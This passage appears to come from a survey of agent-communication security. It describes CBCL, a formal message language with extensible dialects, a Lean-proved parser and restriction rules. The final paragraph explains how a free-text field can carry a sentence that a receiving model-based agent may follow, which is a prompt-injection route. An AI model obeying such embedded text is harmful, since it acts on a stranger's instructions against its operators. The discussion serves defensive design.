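Agents also send each other instructions in English, and a stranger's text can travel inside them. O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, designed a formal language for these messages and presented it at that year's LangSec workshop. The language has eight basic types of message. One agent could ask another for a region like this:

```
(ask @deployer "Which region?")
```

Agents can also define new types of message and share the definitions with each other. A logistics company could define `track-shipment`, which takes a package number and expands into an ordinary message to the company's tracking service. A group of such definitions is called a dialect.

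A format that can extend itself may slowly turn into a programming language, so CBCL's software checks three rules before it installs a dialect:

- **No recursion:** a definition can't use itself, either directly or through other definitions.
- **Limited resources:** a message can have at most 64 levels of nesting and expand to at most 8,192 characters, and checking a dialect can take at most one second.
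- **A protected core:** a dialect can't redefine any of the eight basic types.

Every message in a dialect begins with a tag that names the dialect and so determines which grammar the parser uses. O'Connor proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, that CBCL remains a deterministic context-free language however many dialects an agent installs. Deterministic context-free languages are the most complex class that LangSec's advocates recommend for input. Other proofs establish that the parser accepts exactly the messages that the grammar allows. O'Connor also wrote a faster version of the parser for practical use. It has no such proof, but automated tests compare it with the proved version.

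The restrictions rule out some useful definitions. A dialect can't add up a list of arbitrary length, so CBCL would accept an invoice for items costing 20 and 30 with a total of 60. A dialect also can't check that a reply belongs to the same conversation as an earlier message. The programs that send and receive the messages have to make these checks, outside the part that O'Connor proved safe.

O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses a weakness behind prompt injection, because its parser never confuses the definition of a new message type with a message's content. The parser does keep these separate, but "Which region?" is a free string, so another agent could replace it with any English sentence. A receiving agent that runs on a language model may follow that sentence. The typed handoffs of Jacob and colleagues avoid this by keeping free text away from the model that has the tools. CBCL's grammar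 has no such restriction, so an operator would have to add it.
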